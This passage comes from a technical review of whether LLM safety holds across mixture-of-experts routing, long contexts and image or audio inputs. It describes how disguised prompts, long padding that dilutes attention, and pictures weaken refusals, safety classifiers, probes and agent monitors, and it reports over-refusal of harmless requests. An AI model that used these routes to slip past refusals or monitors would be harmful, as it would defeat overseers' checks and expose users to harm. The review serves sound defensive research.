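Liang and colleagues call the experts with the largest Δ "safety-critical". The term is confusing because these experts are unusually active when safety fails, whereas the safety experts in the counting studies are supposed to make the model refuse.

RASA then alternates between two stages. In the first, it freezes the router and trains only the selected experts to answer the disguised requests with refusals. In the second, it freezes the experts and trains the router to minimise

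L_router = (1/L) Σ D_KL(p_plain ‖ p_disguised), summed over the L layers,

where each p is the average distribution of routing probabilities in a layer. The first stage changes what the experts do, and the second keeps a disguise from sending the request along an unusual route. Three rounds were enough.

Liang and colleagues used OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B, and disguised requests with scrambled text, nested stories and persuasive rewording. After training on all three disguises, OLMoE gave harmless answers 98–100% of the time, up from 10–47%, and Qwen3 did so 100% of the time, up from 4–9%. Qwen3's score on MMLU rose from 74% to 81%, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 94% to 92%. But it refused 24% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 5%. Mixtral gave harmless answers at least 97% of the time, and its MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed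 within two points of the original.

The baselines were the original models, a method that adjusts routing while the model runs, and Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning method. Neither method raised any harmlessness rate by more than eight points. This is unsurprising for Kim and colleagues' method, because it keeps routing close to that of the original model, which already complied with harmful requests disguised in these ways.

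The more informative comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the usual approach for a dense model. The table shows the results after training on scrambled text alone. The figures for full fine-tuning are calculated from the differences that Liang and colleagues report.

| Model and training | Harmless answers, scrambled text | Harmless answers, nested stories (not in training) | GSM8K | Harmless requests refused |
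|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 47% | 10% | 62% | 17% |
| OLMoE, RASA | 100% | 18% | 66% | 12% |
| OLMoE, full fine-tuning | 99% | 100% | 19% | 72% |
| Qwen3, original | 4% | 4% | 94% | 5% |
| Qwen3, RASA | 100% | 50% | 94% | 12% |
| Qwen3, full fine-tuning | 100% | 68% | 88% | 50% |

Full fine-tuning taught both models to refuse, and it generalised better than RASA to a disguise that was not in the training data. It also made them much less useful. A model that refuses most requests will also refuse new attacks, so the better generalisation is less impressive than it looks. RASA's training data contain no ordinary requests. If full fine-tuning used the same data, the excessive refusals may come more from the data than from the architecture, and a dense model might also have refused too much. Liang and colleagues did not train a dense model for comparison.

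One test checked whether full fine-tuning had worked through the router. The fine-tuned OLMoE had to process each prompt along the routes that the original model had used. Harmless answers fell from 99–100% to 54–61%, depending on how the prompt was disguised. This removed between half and three-quarters of the safety gain over the original model. The rest survived, so the experts had also learned some of the safe behavior. Mixtral showed a similar drop of about 40 points. RASA lost only four to six points on OLMoE, but this was an easy test because RASA's training had barely changed the routes.

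This is the best evidence that safety training can work differently in an MoE model, but a safety gain made through the router may still be useful. If the router reliably sends harmful requests to experts that refuse them, users are protected. That protection could be lost if something later changes the routes, such as more fine-tuning or a cheaper way of running the model.

### What happened with the router frozen

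Liang and colleagues also ran each stage of RASA alone. When they trained the selected experts and kept the router frozen, harmless answers to requests in the trained disguise fell by no more than 12 points in the reported results. In one OLMoE run, refusals of harmless requests rose by 12 points. When they trained only the router, safety fell sharply. OLMoE gave harmless answers to 18% of the scrambled requests, fewer than before any training. However, RASA's router stage only matches routes and never uses refusals as training targets, so this result does not show whether training a router directly on refusals could make a model safe.

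On the disguises used in training, updating both parts at once worked nearly as well as alternating between them, but it raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 2 to 11 points in all six runs.

The choice of experts mattered less than the theory suggests. Randomly chosen experts, trained the same way, reached the same high refusal rates on the disguise they were trained on, though the models then refused harmless requests more often, by 22 to 72 percentage points. Liang and colleagues take this as further evidence of rerouting. A simpler explanation is that almost any sizeable group of experts can learn to refuse, and that careful selection mainly limits the side effects.

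Another of their tests is weaker than it appears, because it shows where RASA made its changes but not where the model's refusals originally came from. Returning the selected experts to their original weights cut harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts cut them only to 92%. But RASA had changed only the selected experts, so most of the random ones already had their original weights.

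The location of the selected experts also depended on the selection method. When experts were selected batch by batch, 86–96% of those selected in OLMoE were in the first four of its 16 layers. When Liang and colleagues averaged Δ over all batches before ranking, the top experts were spread almost evenly across the layers.

### Keeping the routes during fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues studied what happens when a customer fine-tunes a safe model on their own data. Some of the data may be harmful, and even harmless data can weaken refusals. They measured how far the router's probabilities on harmful requests drifted from the original model's. In three MoE models, both this drift and the share of unsafe answers grew during fine-tuning.

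Their method, SafeMoE, adds a penalty on the drift:

L = L_task + mean of D_KL(p_original ‖ p_current),

where the mean runs over all layers and a set of 100 harmful requests, and p is the router's distribution at the last token of the request. The method computes the original probabilities once and applies the penalty periodically, which adds about 2% to training time.

Each model in the table learned either to summarise dialogues or to write SQL queries, from 5,000 examples with 500 harmful ones mixed in. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe answers on JailbreakBench after the summarising task and after the SQL task. The other four defences come from work on dense models. SafeInstr adds safe examples to the data, SaLoRA starts the LoRA matrices from values chosen to preserve safety, and Antidote and SafeDelta edit the weights after training.

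| Defence | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 / 64 | 49 / 37 | 70 / 72 |
| SafeInstr | 46 / 41 | 11 / 8 | 25 / 21 |
| SaLoRA | 24 / 40 | 28 / 33 | 66 / 74 |
| Antidote | 40 / 44 | 18 / 29 | 70 / 62 |
| SafeDelta | 13 / 33 | 22 / 30 | 47 / 72 |
| SafeMoE | 5 / 17 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 4 |

The dense-model defences lowered the rate of unsafe answers in 21 of 24 cases, so they carried over to some extent, but SafeMoE did better in every case. SafeInstr was the only one of the four that helped in all six settings, perhaps because it changes the data and does not depend on which weights are active. Kim and colleagues think the other three are less effective because they rely on every parameter always being in use. This is plausible, but the comparison includes no dense model, so it does not show how much protection the methods lost when applied to mixture-of-experts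 models. The results also depend on how the methods were tuned. Kim and colleagues allowed each rival method to reduce task accuracy by at most about 1%. A stronger setting of Antidote on OLMoE would have reduced unsafe answers on the summarising task from 40% to 18%, while lowering the summary score from 48.7 to 48.1.

SafeMoE lowered the three models' task accuracy by at most one point. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned five larger models on 500 purely harmful examples. Unsafe answers rose to 67–84% without SafeMoE's penalty and stayed at 2–8% with it. Mixtral 8x22B, the largest at 141 billion parameters, scored 78.9% on a version of MMLU before fine-tuning, 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 78.4% after fine-tuning with SafeMoE. The penalty helped GPT-OSS 20B less, with corresponding scores of 85.4%, 77.5% and 79.6%. Kim and colleagues did not test the dense-model defences on these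 five models.

Most of this fine-tuning applied LoRA only to attention. The router and expert weights never changed, yet routing drifted and safety fell. The router computes its scores as r = Wx, where x is a vector that attention helps produce. If fine-tuning changes x by δ, the scores change by Wδ even though W is fixed. Applying LoRA only to attention, as is common, may therefore change which experts handle harmful requests.

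Since fine-tuning changed the attention weights, it may have weakened refusals directly and shifted the routes as a side effect. SafeMoE's routing penalty might then help by keeping the model's internal vectors for harmful requests close to the originals, rather than by preserving the routes themselves. Applying an equally strong penalty directly to those vectors would separate the two explanations. SafeMoE also cut unsafe answers from 58% to 2% when Kim and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's weights, so its benefit does not depend on LoRA.

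### Why reinforcement learning is less stable

In a production pipeline, safety training comes before or alongside a great deal of reinforcement learning. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), by Zheng, Lin and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, explains why reinforcement learning is harder to run on MoE models.

Laboratories usually write the answers with one program, built for fast generation, and compute the updates with another. The update has to correct for any difference between the model that wrote the answer and the model in training. For each token the correction is a ratio of probabilities, which Zheng and colleagues split into two factors:

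π_new / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_new / π_old).

Here μ_old is the probability that the generating program gave the token, π_old is the probability that the training program computes from the same weights, and π_new is the probability after further updates. The first factor reflects numerical differences between the programs, and the second reflects how much the model has changed since it generated the answer.

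The reward belongs to the whole answer, so the exact correction is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Common algorithms work token by token, in effect replacing the product with a sum:

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)… ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + …

This is accurate only when the δs are tiny. For a 1,000-token answer, if every δ is 0.0001, the product is 1.105 and the sum is 1.100. If every δ is 0.002, the product is 7.4 and the sum is 3.

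A small numerical difference normally has a small effect on δ in a dense model, but in an MoE model it can change which expert runs. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error may reverse their order, and the token then goes through different weights in the two programs. Updates to the model can also change which expert runs. Both factors in the ratio become less reliable, and training can fail.

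One remedy, Routing Replay, records the experts chosen earlier and makes the training program reuse them. Zheng and colleagues tested it on a 30-billion-parameter MoE model in runs that took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. A basic algorithm with the correction above was the most stable when they used each batch of answers for a single update. Splitting batches for several updates was faster, but stable training then required both Routing Replay and clipping, a rule that ignores tokens whose probability has moved too far.

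Replay also has a drawback, because it trains the model along routes that the current router might not choose. Later work tries to reduce this mismatch. *PR2* (2026) predicts how the router will change over the next few updates, so that the recorded routes are less out of date. *Router Drift Control* (2026) filters the training data according to routing instead of using replay. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) considers freezing the router and tests two forms of replay. Routes would still change with a frozen router, as they did with attention-only LoRA.

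Zheng and colleagues judged stability by rewards, benchmark scores and the model's internal statistics, so their results do not show whether refusals persist. They found that models with different supervised starting points reached similar final performance after long, stable training. Whether differences in safety would also fade is unknown, but it matters to anyone who hopes that an early intervention will last. If researchers apply a reinforcement-learning recipe from a dense model unchanged to an MoE model and safety gets worse, unstable training is one possible cause, and they need to rule it out before blaming the reward.

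### Which methods carried over

Ordinary refusal training carried over well to MoE models for plain requests, as did the finding that the residual stream contains a refusal direction. Adding safe examples to fine-tuning data had the same kind of effect, though its size ranged from modest to large. Methods that edit particular weights were less dependable. Full fine-tuning on refusals made MoE models refuse, but it worked partly through the router and made the models much less useful. RASA and SafeMoE gave better results on the same models, but each solves a narrower problem than making a model safe in general. RASA raised the share of harmless answers to only 68% on OLMoE and 76% on Qwen3 against a fixed set of multi-turn attacks. A version of RASA designed for attackers that adapt during the conversation reached 45–55% against them on OLMoE.

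The models in these experiments are far smaller than frontier systems. RASA's largest test model has 47 billion parameters and SafeMoE's has 141 billion, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Liang and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, the previous generation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's first three layers also assign experts by token identity, so they have no learned router for either method to train. Disguising a request by changing its words will change the routes in those layers regardless of safety training. Any protection would have to come from the experts themselves, from attention or from the later layers, and none of these studies tested a model built that way.

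## Long contexts: do refusals and safety classifiers hold?

A model that refuses a harmful request in a 50-word prompt may respond differently when the same request sits among 100,000 tokens of code or documents. Most safety results come from short prompts, but agents and document tools often fill much more of the context window. A finding may therefore not hold even for the same model when the context is longer.

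Most safety datasets contain short prompts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) collected 17 standard ones, whose average prompt lengths range from 8 to 182 words. These are test sets, and the leading laboratories do not publish their training data, but a model that learned to refuse only from prompts of this length would not have been trained to refuse at 100,000 tokens.

In a longer text, attention also has more to cover. A token's attention weights come from a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one. If a harmful passage has m tokens that each score s points above the n other tokens, its share of the attention is

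share = m·eˢ / (m·eˢ + n).

With m = 100 and s = 3, the passage gets 69% of the attention in a 1,000-token prompt and 2% in a 100,000-token prompt. A model could learn to score such passages higher, but training on short examples does little to teach this.

An instruction far back in a long context may also affect the model in ways that training on short refusal examples never corrected. Many transformers encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Pretraining usually includes far more pairs of tokens a few thousand tokens apart than 100,000 apart, because developers such as DeepSeek-AI start it on short sequences.

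### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced LongSafety, a benchmark for long-context tasks, and described the subject as under-explored. Their inputs had about 5,000 tokens. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) used inputs of up to 200,000 tokens and tested agents with tools instead of chat answers.

Hadeliya and colleagues used AgentHarm, a benchmark with 44 harmful tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation, and harmless tasks for comparison. Its tools are simulated. To make sure the models could do the tasks, they chose the easiest version, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call. They used a rubric to score how much of each task the agent completed and a language model to judge whether the agent had refused.

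They then added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, fiction, text on the task's general topic, or descriptions of other tasks. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task description.

| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | About 5% without padding, nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 |
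| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | About 80% without padding, falling after 5,000 tokens to 10–40% at 200,000 | Fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000, and to zero at 200,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | 10–20% in most categories, slightly lower up to 50,000, with a jump near the window's limit | Fell by about 10 points at the longest padding |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Very high, with no fall up to 150,000 | Steady up to 10,000, not tested further |

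Refusal rates rose in one model, fell in another and stayed high in a third. It is unclear how far Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from its original 80%, because the paper's abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens while its results section describes a drop by half.

Hadeliya and colleagues report that models with context windows of one to two million tokens lost more than 50% of their performance at 100,000 tokens. This fits Grok 4 Fast well. But in their more detailed account, GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmless tasks halved at 200,000 tokens, so its loss at 100,000 was probably smaller.

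GPT-4.1-nano's results on harmful tasks also depended on the kind of padding. It did best with fiction, then with text on the task's topic, then with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Results with random tokens may therefore overstate the damage from ordinary documents. In both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, padding before the task did less damage than padding after it. Working agents are usually closer to the second case, since the task comes first and tool results accumulate after it.

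### Refusing and failing

An agent can score low on a harmful task because it refused or because it failed to carry out the task. GPT-4.1-nano did both. The share of harmful tasks that it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, a factor of 0.63, and its performance on harmless tasks halved. If the two effects are independent, its score on harmful tasks should fall to 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.32 of the original, which matches the threefold drop that Hadeliya and colleagues measured. This check is rough because agents that refuse midway keep credit for the steps they completed, and some failures on harmless tasks may also be refusals.

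The additional refusals may have little to do with safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers them, and *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found a similar rise on harmless questions with a false premise. Claude Haiku did not decline any of these questions at 2,000 tokens, but it declined 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 78.8% at 512,000. More refusals here do not mean that a model recognises harm better, as with the MoE models that refused too much after full fine-tuning.

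Grok 4 Fast's loss of refusals did not lead it to complete more harmful tasks, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer do harmless tasks either. The same loss would be dangerous in a model that stays capable at that length. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to this case. Up to 50,000 tokens, it refused slightly less often, stayed capable, and scored higher on harmful tasks.

Some agents refused only after calling tools. These delayed refusals were a small part of the total, but their share grew with context length, especially in Grok 4 Fast. An agent that refuses late may already have done part of a harmful task, such as gathering information for a fraud before declining to send the message.

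Only one of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.1, has open weights. Hadeliya and colleagues accessed all four through online services that may apply their own filters, and those filters could have caused some of the changes in refusal.

Models refuse more consistently when they only have to answer in text and the harmful request is plainly worded. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by inserting 100 harmful requests word for word into the text of books and telling the models to describe the procedure. The average share of safe responses was 100% without the book text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. At 64,000 tokens, the six open models averaged 98% and the nine closed ones 92%. Most of the difference comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 55%. The open models' results were similar to those of most closed models,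 but gave no indication that Gemini 3 Flash would differ.

These rates also include answers that missed the request, because Fu and colleagues counted a response as safe unless a judge gave it the highest score for harm. On harmless requests hidden in the same way, the open model GPT-OSS 20B succeeded 95% of the time without book text and 75% at 64,000 tokens. Part of its 99% safe share at that length may therefore come from harmful requests that it overlooked.

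Models can also stop obeying prohibitions in a system prompt in far shorter conversations. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models. Compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100%. Gamage attributes this to the examples a model leaves in the conversation when it follows a positive instruction, which encourage it to continue. Obeying a prohibition leaves no such example. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that compressing the context can also weaken refusals in open models, though the compression method it tested differs from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

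### Safety classifiers: dilution or length?

Developers often back up refusals with a safety classifier, a separate model that reads a prompt or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues tested 13 open-weight classifiers with 4 to 20 billion parameters. They ran two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, for 15 sets of results.

Each test placed a short safe or unsafe passage inside Wikipedia text. The full texts ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, or more than 40,000 tokens for the longest. From the shortest texts to the longest, average recall of unsafe content (the share of unsafe passages labeled unsafe) fell by 50.1 percentage points, while average recall of safe content (the share of safe passages labeled safe) fell by only 1.3. The table gives six of the 15 results.

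| Classifier | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 84% | 81% | 69% | 81% | 80% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92% | 87% | 50% | 67% | 78% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% | 85% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 26% | 15% | 92% | 98% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 8B | 78% | 37% | 17% | 86% | 54% |
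| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 14% | 0% | 84% | 57% |

Safe recall changed little on average because it rose for some classifiers and fell for others. Most classifiers labelled more texts safe, both safe and unsafe ones, which raises safe recall without making them better at telling the two apart. WildGuard and Nemotron Guard V3 gave no readable verdict on 36–40% of the longest texts, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors.

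Adding harmless text makes the input longer and reduces the share of it that is unsafe. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues ran a second condition that filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe passage, so the input grew just as long but the unsafe share stayed at 100%. The averages below cover the 13 classifiers, using the strict setting for any classifier that had two settings.

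| Condition | What changes | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text around one unsafe passage | Length and dilution | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Unsafe passage repeated throughout | Length only | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

If we subtract one fall from the other, dilution accounts for 33 points, or about two-thirds of the loss. The effect of length on a single passage could be larger than 17.9 points, because repetition makes the task easier by letting a classifier that has trouble reading distant text judge by the nearest copy.

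Measurements inside six of the classifiers support the dilution explanation. Between the shortest and longest harmless texts, the final token's attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five. Chen and colleagues then limited the classifiers to parts of texts of 8,192 words or more. Recall was 47.8% with the whole text, 70.2% with only the unsafe passage, and 24.0% with an equally short piece of the harmless text, so the gain did not come from shortening alone. All six classifiers use full attention. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's selective attention limits how many tokens compete for attention in some layers, but it could leave out the unsafe passage altogether.

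Recall was also higher for unsafe passages at the beginning or end of a prompt than for those in between, and the gap grew from 7 points in 256-word prompts to 31 points in 16,384-word prompts. A test that always puts the harmful request last would miss much of the problem.

### Probes on Gemini

Google DeepMind encountered the same weakness in a closed, deployed system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes using probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. The model computes these vectors anyway, so running a probe adds very little computation.

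The probes' training set contained 3,175 prompts. All but 41 were single requests, and nearly all were short. In the long tests, attack requests came before, after or between collections of code. Harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe takes the average over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ, summed over the tokens j,

where xⱼ is the vector for token j and w is a learned direction. If each of 100 attack tokens contributes 10 points more than an ordinary token, they raise the score by 1 in a 1,000-token prompt and by 0.001 in a million-token prompt. An attention probe replaces the plain average with learned weights, but these go through a softmax and so suffer from dilution too.

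Kramár and colleagues fixed this by training an attention probe on long prompts and by designing a second probe that needs only short prompts for training. The second probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the score. The table compares these probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the prompt.

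| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained at length | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest token instead of average | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with instructions | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
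| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Both repairs worked, but training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because the internal vectors for such long texts did not fit in the chips' memory. The rolling-window probe performed nearly as well without that expense. Using only the highest-scoring token caught every long attack but raised the false alarm rate on harmless long prompts to 44%, since a longer text has more chances to contain a misleading token. Kramár and colleagues set the alarm thresholds on short data, so only a test on long harmless prompts could reveal this problem.

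They also tried the probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with training and test data of the same kind. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The median was 0.983 for the ordinary attention probe and 0.979 for the rolling-window probe. Someone choosing between them on these results would have picked the attention probe, which missed 88% of long attacks on Gemini. The length of the test inputs mattered more than whether the model was open, because the two probes differed by only 1.4 points on short attacks on Gemini itself.

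### What testing and training at length can repair

Dilution is the easiest of these failures to fix. Chen and colleagues reduced it without retraining by splitting the text into chunks and flagging the whole text if the classifier flagged any chunk. They measured the result with F1, a score that penalises both missed unsafe texts and false alarms. On texts of 32,768 words, splitting into 256-word chunks raised the average F1 of six classifiers from 40 to 78.

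Chunking raises the risk of false alarms more than Chen and colleagues' main benchmark shows, because small error rates add up over many chunks. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and the errors are independent, it has a 72% chance of flagging a harmless text of 128 chunks, the number in the longest texts. Such errors were unusually rare in the benchmark because Chen and colleagues had removed any piece of their Wikipedia text that at least one of a group of classifiers flagged as unsafe. Their full method, which chooses the chunk size by length, also raised F1 when the filler was chat logs, code or Chinese text. But 58% of the examples in their main benchmark are unsafe, whereas attacks are rare in real traffic, so false alarms matter much more there. A developer would need to set the threshold on long, ordinary traffic before using such a system.

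Training on long prompts helped less with other weaknesses. The probe trained this way missed 29% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 36% for the attention probe trained only on short prompts. It missed 36% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories, compared with 43%. On a set of known jailbreaks, it did slightly worse than the short-prompt probe.

Large general models used as classifiers also have trouble when the harmful content is subtle. A 2026 blog post describes tests of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as monitors of coding agents. After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, they missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. Reminders after each tool call helped them catch obvious attacks, but not subtler ones with harmless activity before and after them. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on invented one-line attacks in transcripts of up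 to 65,000 tokens greatly improved its detection of similar attacks, but did not significantly improve its detection of the subtler ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's good results on long prompts may therefore depend on the attacks being explicit requests.

A classifier that reads a text in chunks or short windows can also miss harm that is spread across it, because each piece may look harmless. Fu and colleagues found that models themselves were much less safe when they had to assemble a harmful request from scattered fragments, and that more reasoning reduced the problem but didn't remove it. To catch such a request, a separate classifier would have to read the fragments together, which brings back the dilution that chunking avoids.

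The main model's refusals are harder to fix than a classifier, because the model often can't do its job on isolated chunks of the context. An obvious remedy is to train the model on long refusal examples, but Hadeliya and colleagues did not test this. Their results suggest that developers would have to check such a remedy on each model, since making refusals more frequent could help Grok 4 Fast but worsen GPT-4.1-nano's excess refusals.

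## Images, audio and screens: does safety learned on text carry over?

Safety training on text carries over only partly to pictures and speech. In one open model, training on text alone cut harmful answers by 63% when requests were written and by 35% when the same requests were in pictures. How much carries over varies widely among other models, and training on several kinds of input from the start has not reliably closed the gap.

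### How a picture enters the model

Most open research on this subject uses models with an attached encoder. The developer starts with a finished text model and adds a vision encoder E and a projector P, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the format the text model uses. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 256 vectors, one for each square of 32 by 32 pixels. For square j the text model receives

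hⱼ = P(E(picture)ⱼ)

and processes it in the same sequence as the vectors for the words in the prompt.

The new parts then learn from pictures paired with text. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the simplest method, in which the text model's weights stay frozen. Its answers to plain text can't change, but it also never learns to refuse harmful requests made through pictures. Many developers also train the text model, which changes the weights that hold its safety training.

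A natively multimodal model, whose main training includes images, may use a separate image encoder (late fusion) or process text and images in one network from the first layer (early fusion). *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) found no inherent advantage for late fusion, and early fusion performed better on small training budgets. The paper compared general performance and did not measure refusals.

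A model that learned to refuse harmful requests from text may not refuse them when part of the request is in a picture, because the picture's vectors are unfamiliar. Each text token enters the model as a vector from a fixed table, so safety training on text covers only combinations of those vectors, while a picture's vectors can lie anywhere. Suppose a model refuses when the score w · h exceeds a threshold b, where h is its internal vector at the end of the prompt and w is a refusal direction. If moving part of the request into a picture changes h by δ, the score changes by w · δ. If w · δ is −3, a request that scored 2 above the threshold as text would score 1 below it, and the model would answer.

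*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in four open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. In text requests, a boundary between the models' internal vectors governed whether they refused. The vectors for most harmful requests with pictures fell on the side where the models don't refuse. When the researchers pushed the vectors across the boundary, the models refused even harmless requests. This suggests that the models could still refuse after visual training, but that harmful requests with pictures usually didn't trigger a refusal.

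Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for individual neurons behind refusals in ten open models. They found 48 to 130 per model for text and at most nine for pictures. Switching off the text neurons also cut refusals of harmful pictures by 20 percentage points on average, so the models refuse pictures partly through the mechanism they learned for text. The study found no comparable set of neurons behind the remaining picture refusals.

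### The same request in two forms

Zhang, Li and colleagues gave four open models 972 harmful requests, once as text and once as text with a picture. The average refusal rate was 31.6 percentage points lower with the picture. Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision fell from about 80% to below 50%, and two older LLaVA models refused less than 5% of the requests with a picture. The drop was smaller but still large in two closed models, at 26.0 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 22.1 for Gemini 3 Flash.

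Trouble reading the images does not explain the drops. Two AI judges found that at least 97% of the harmful pairs had the same intent, and 83–98% of the answers that were not refusals dealt at least partly with the harmful request.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reached a different result using 363 pairs of text and picture prompts written by professional red teamers, who try to make models misbehave. Human raters judged 26% of GPT-5's answers to the text prompts harmful, and 27% of its answers to the picture prompts. The text and picture figures were 20% and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33% and 35% for Alibaba's Qwen Omni, and 60% and 50% for Mistral's Pixtral Large, which did worse on text.

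The two results are compatible. In one study, red teamers had already designed the text versions to get past refusals, so adding a picture could make less difference. The other study used requests that models often refuse as text. The studies also measured different outcomes, since an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), pictures barely changed the open models' rate of unsafe answers but made many answers short and useless. Neither a refusal rate nor a harm rate alone would describe that change well.

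### Does training on pictures from the start help?

None of these studies trained the same model both ways and compared its refusals. The nearest substitute is Li and colleagues' set of ten released models, six with attached encoders and four that their developers present as natively multimodal. The table gives the percentage of 472 harmful requests that each model refused. In the last two columns, the text of the prompt was a neutral question and the harmful content was in the picture.

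| Model | Design | Written request | Harmful scene | Harmful text in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Attached | 91 | 62 | 79 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Attached | 86 | 56 | 72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Attached | 97 | 89 | 95 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Attached | 98 | 89 | 98 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Attached | 92 | 58 | 89 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Attached | 91 | 55 | 87 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Native | 100 | 93 | 100 |
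| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | Native | 99 | 51 | 94 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Native | 95 | 89 | 100 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Native | 79 | 10 | 62 |

The average fall from written request to harmful scene is 24 points for the attached-encoder models and 32 for the native ones. Without GLM, the native average would be 20, so which design looks better depends on that one model. The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B differ by 43 points on harmful scenes, far more than the two designs do on average. Some of the fall may come from the test, because Li and colleagues selected requests that models reliably refuse as text, and a scene can be more ambiguous than a sentence.

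Google describes its Gemini models as natively multimodal, while OpenAI and Anthropic have published less about how GPT-5 and Claude learned to process pictures. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents 972 harmful requests in 24 formats drawn from text, pictures, video and audio. It counts only cases where a separate question showed that the model had understood the input. The table compares inputs in a single medium, including text, with inputs that combine audio, text and either a picture or video.

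| Model | Harmful answers, one kind | Harmful answers, combined | Refusals, one kind | Refusals, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 11% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7% | 28% | 76% | 64% |
| Qwen3-Omni (open) | 11% | 24% | 75% | 62% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 (open) | 18% | 60% | 63% | 28% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to treating all forms of input alike, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did not, and its harmful answers rose more than those of the open Qwen3-Omni. Native training may make consistent refusals easier, but a developer who collects safety examples mostly as text could still leave the same gap in a native model.

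### Blank pictures and silent recordings

Attaching a blank image to a question can make a model more likely to refuse it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, added the same blank image to 100 harmless questions that sound dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%, GPT-4o mini's from 12% to 46%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 11% to 34%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant change. On plainly neutral instructions, only Flash-Lite's refusal rate rose by more than two percentage points.

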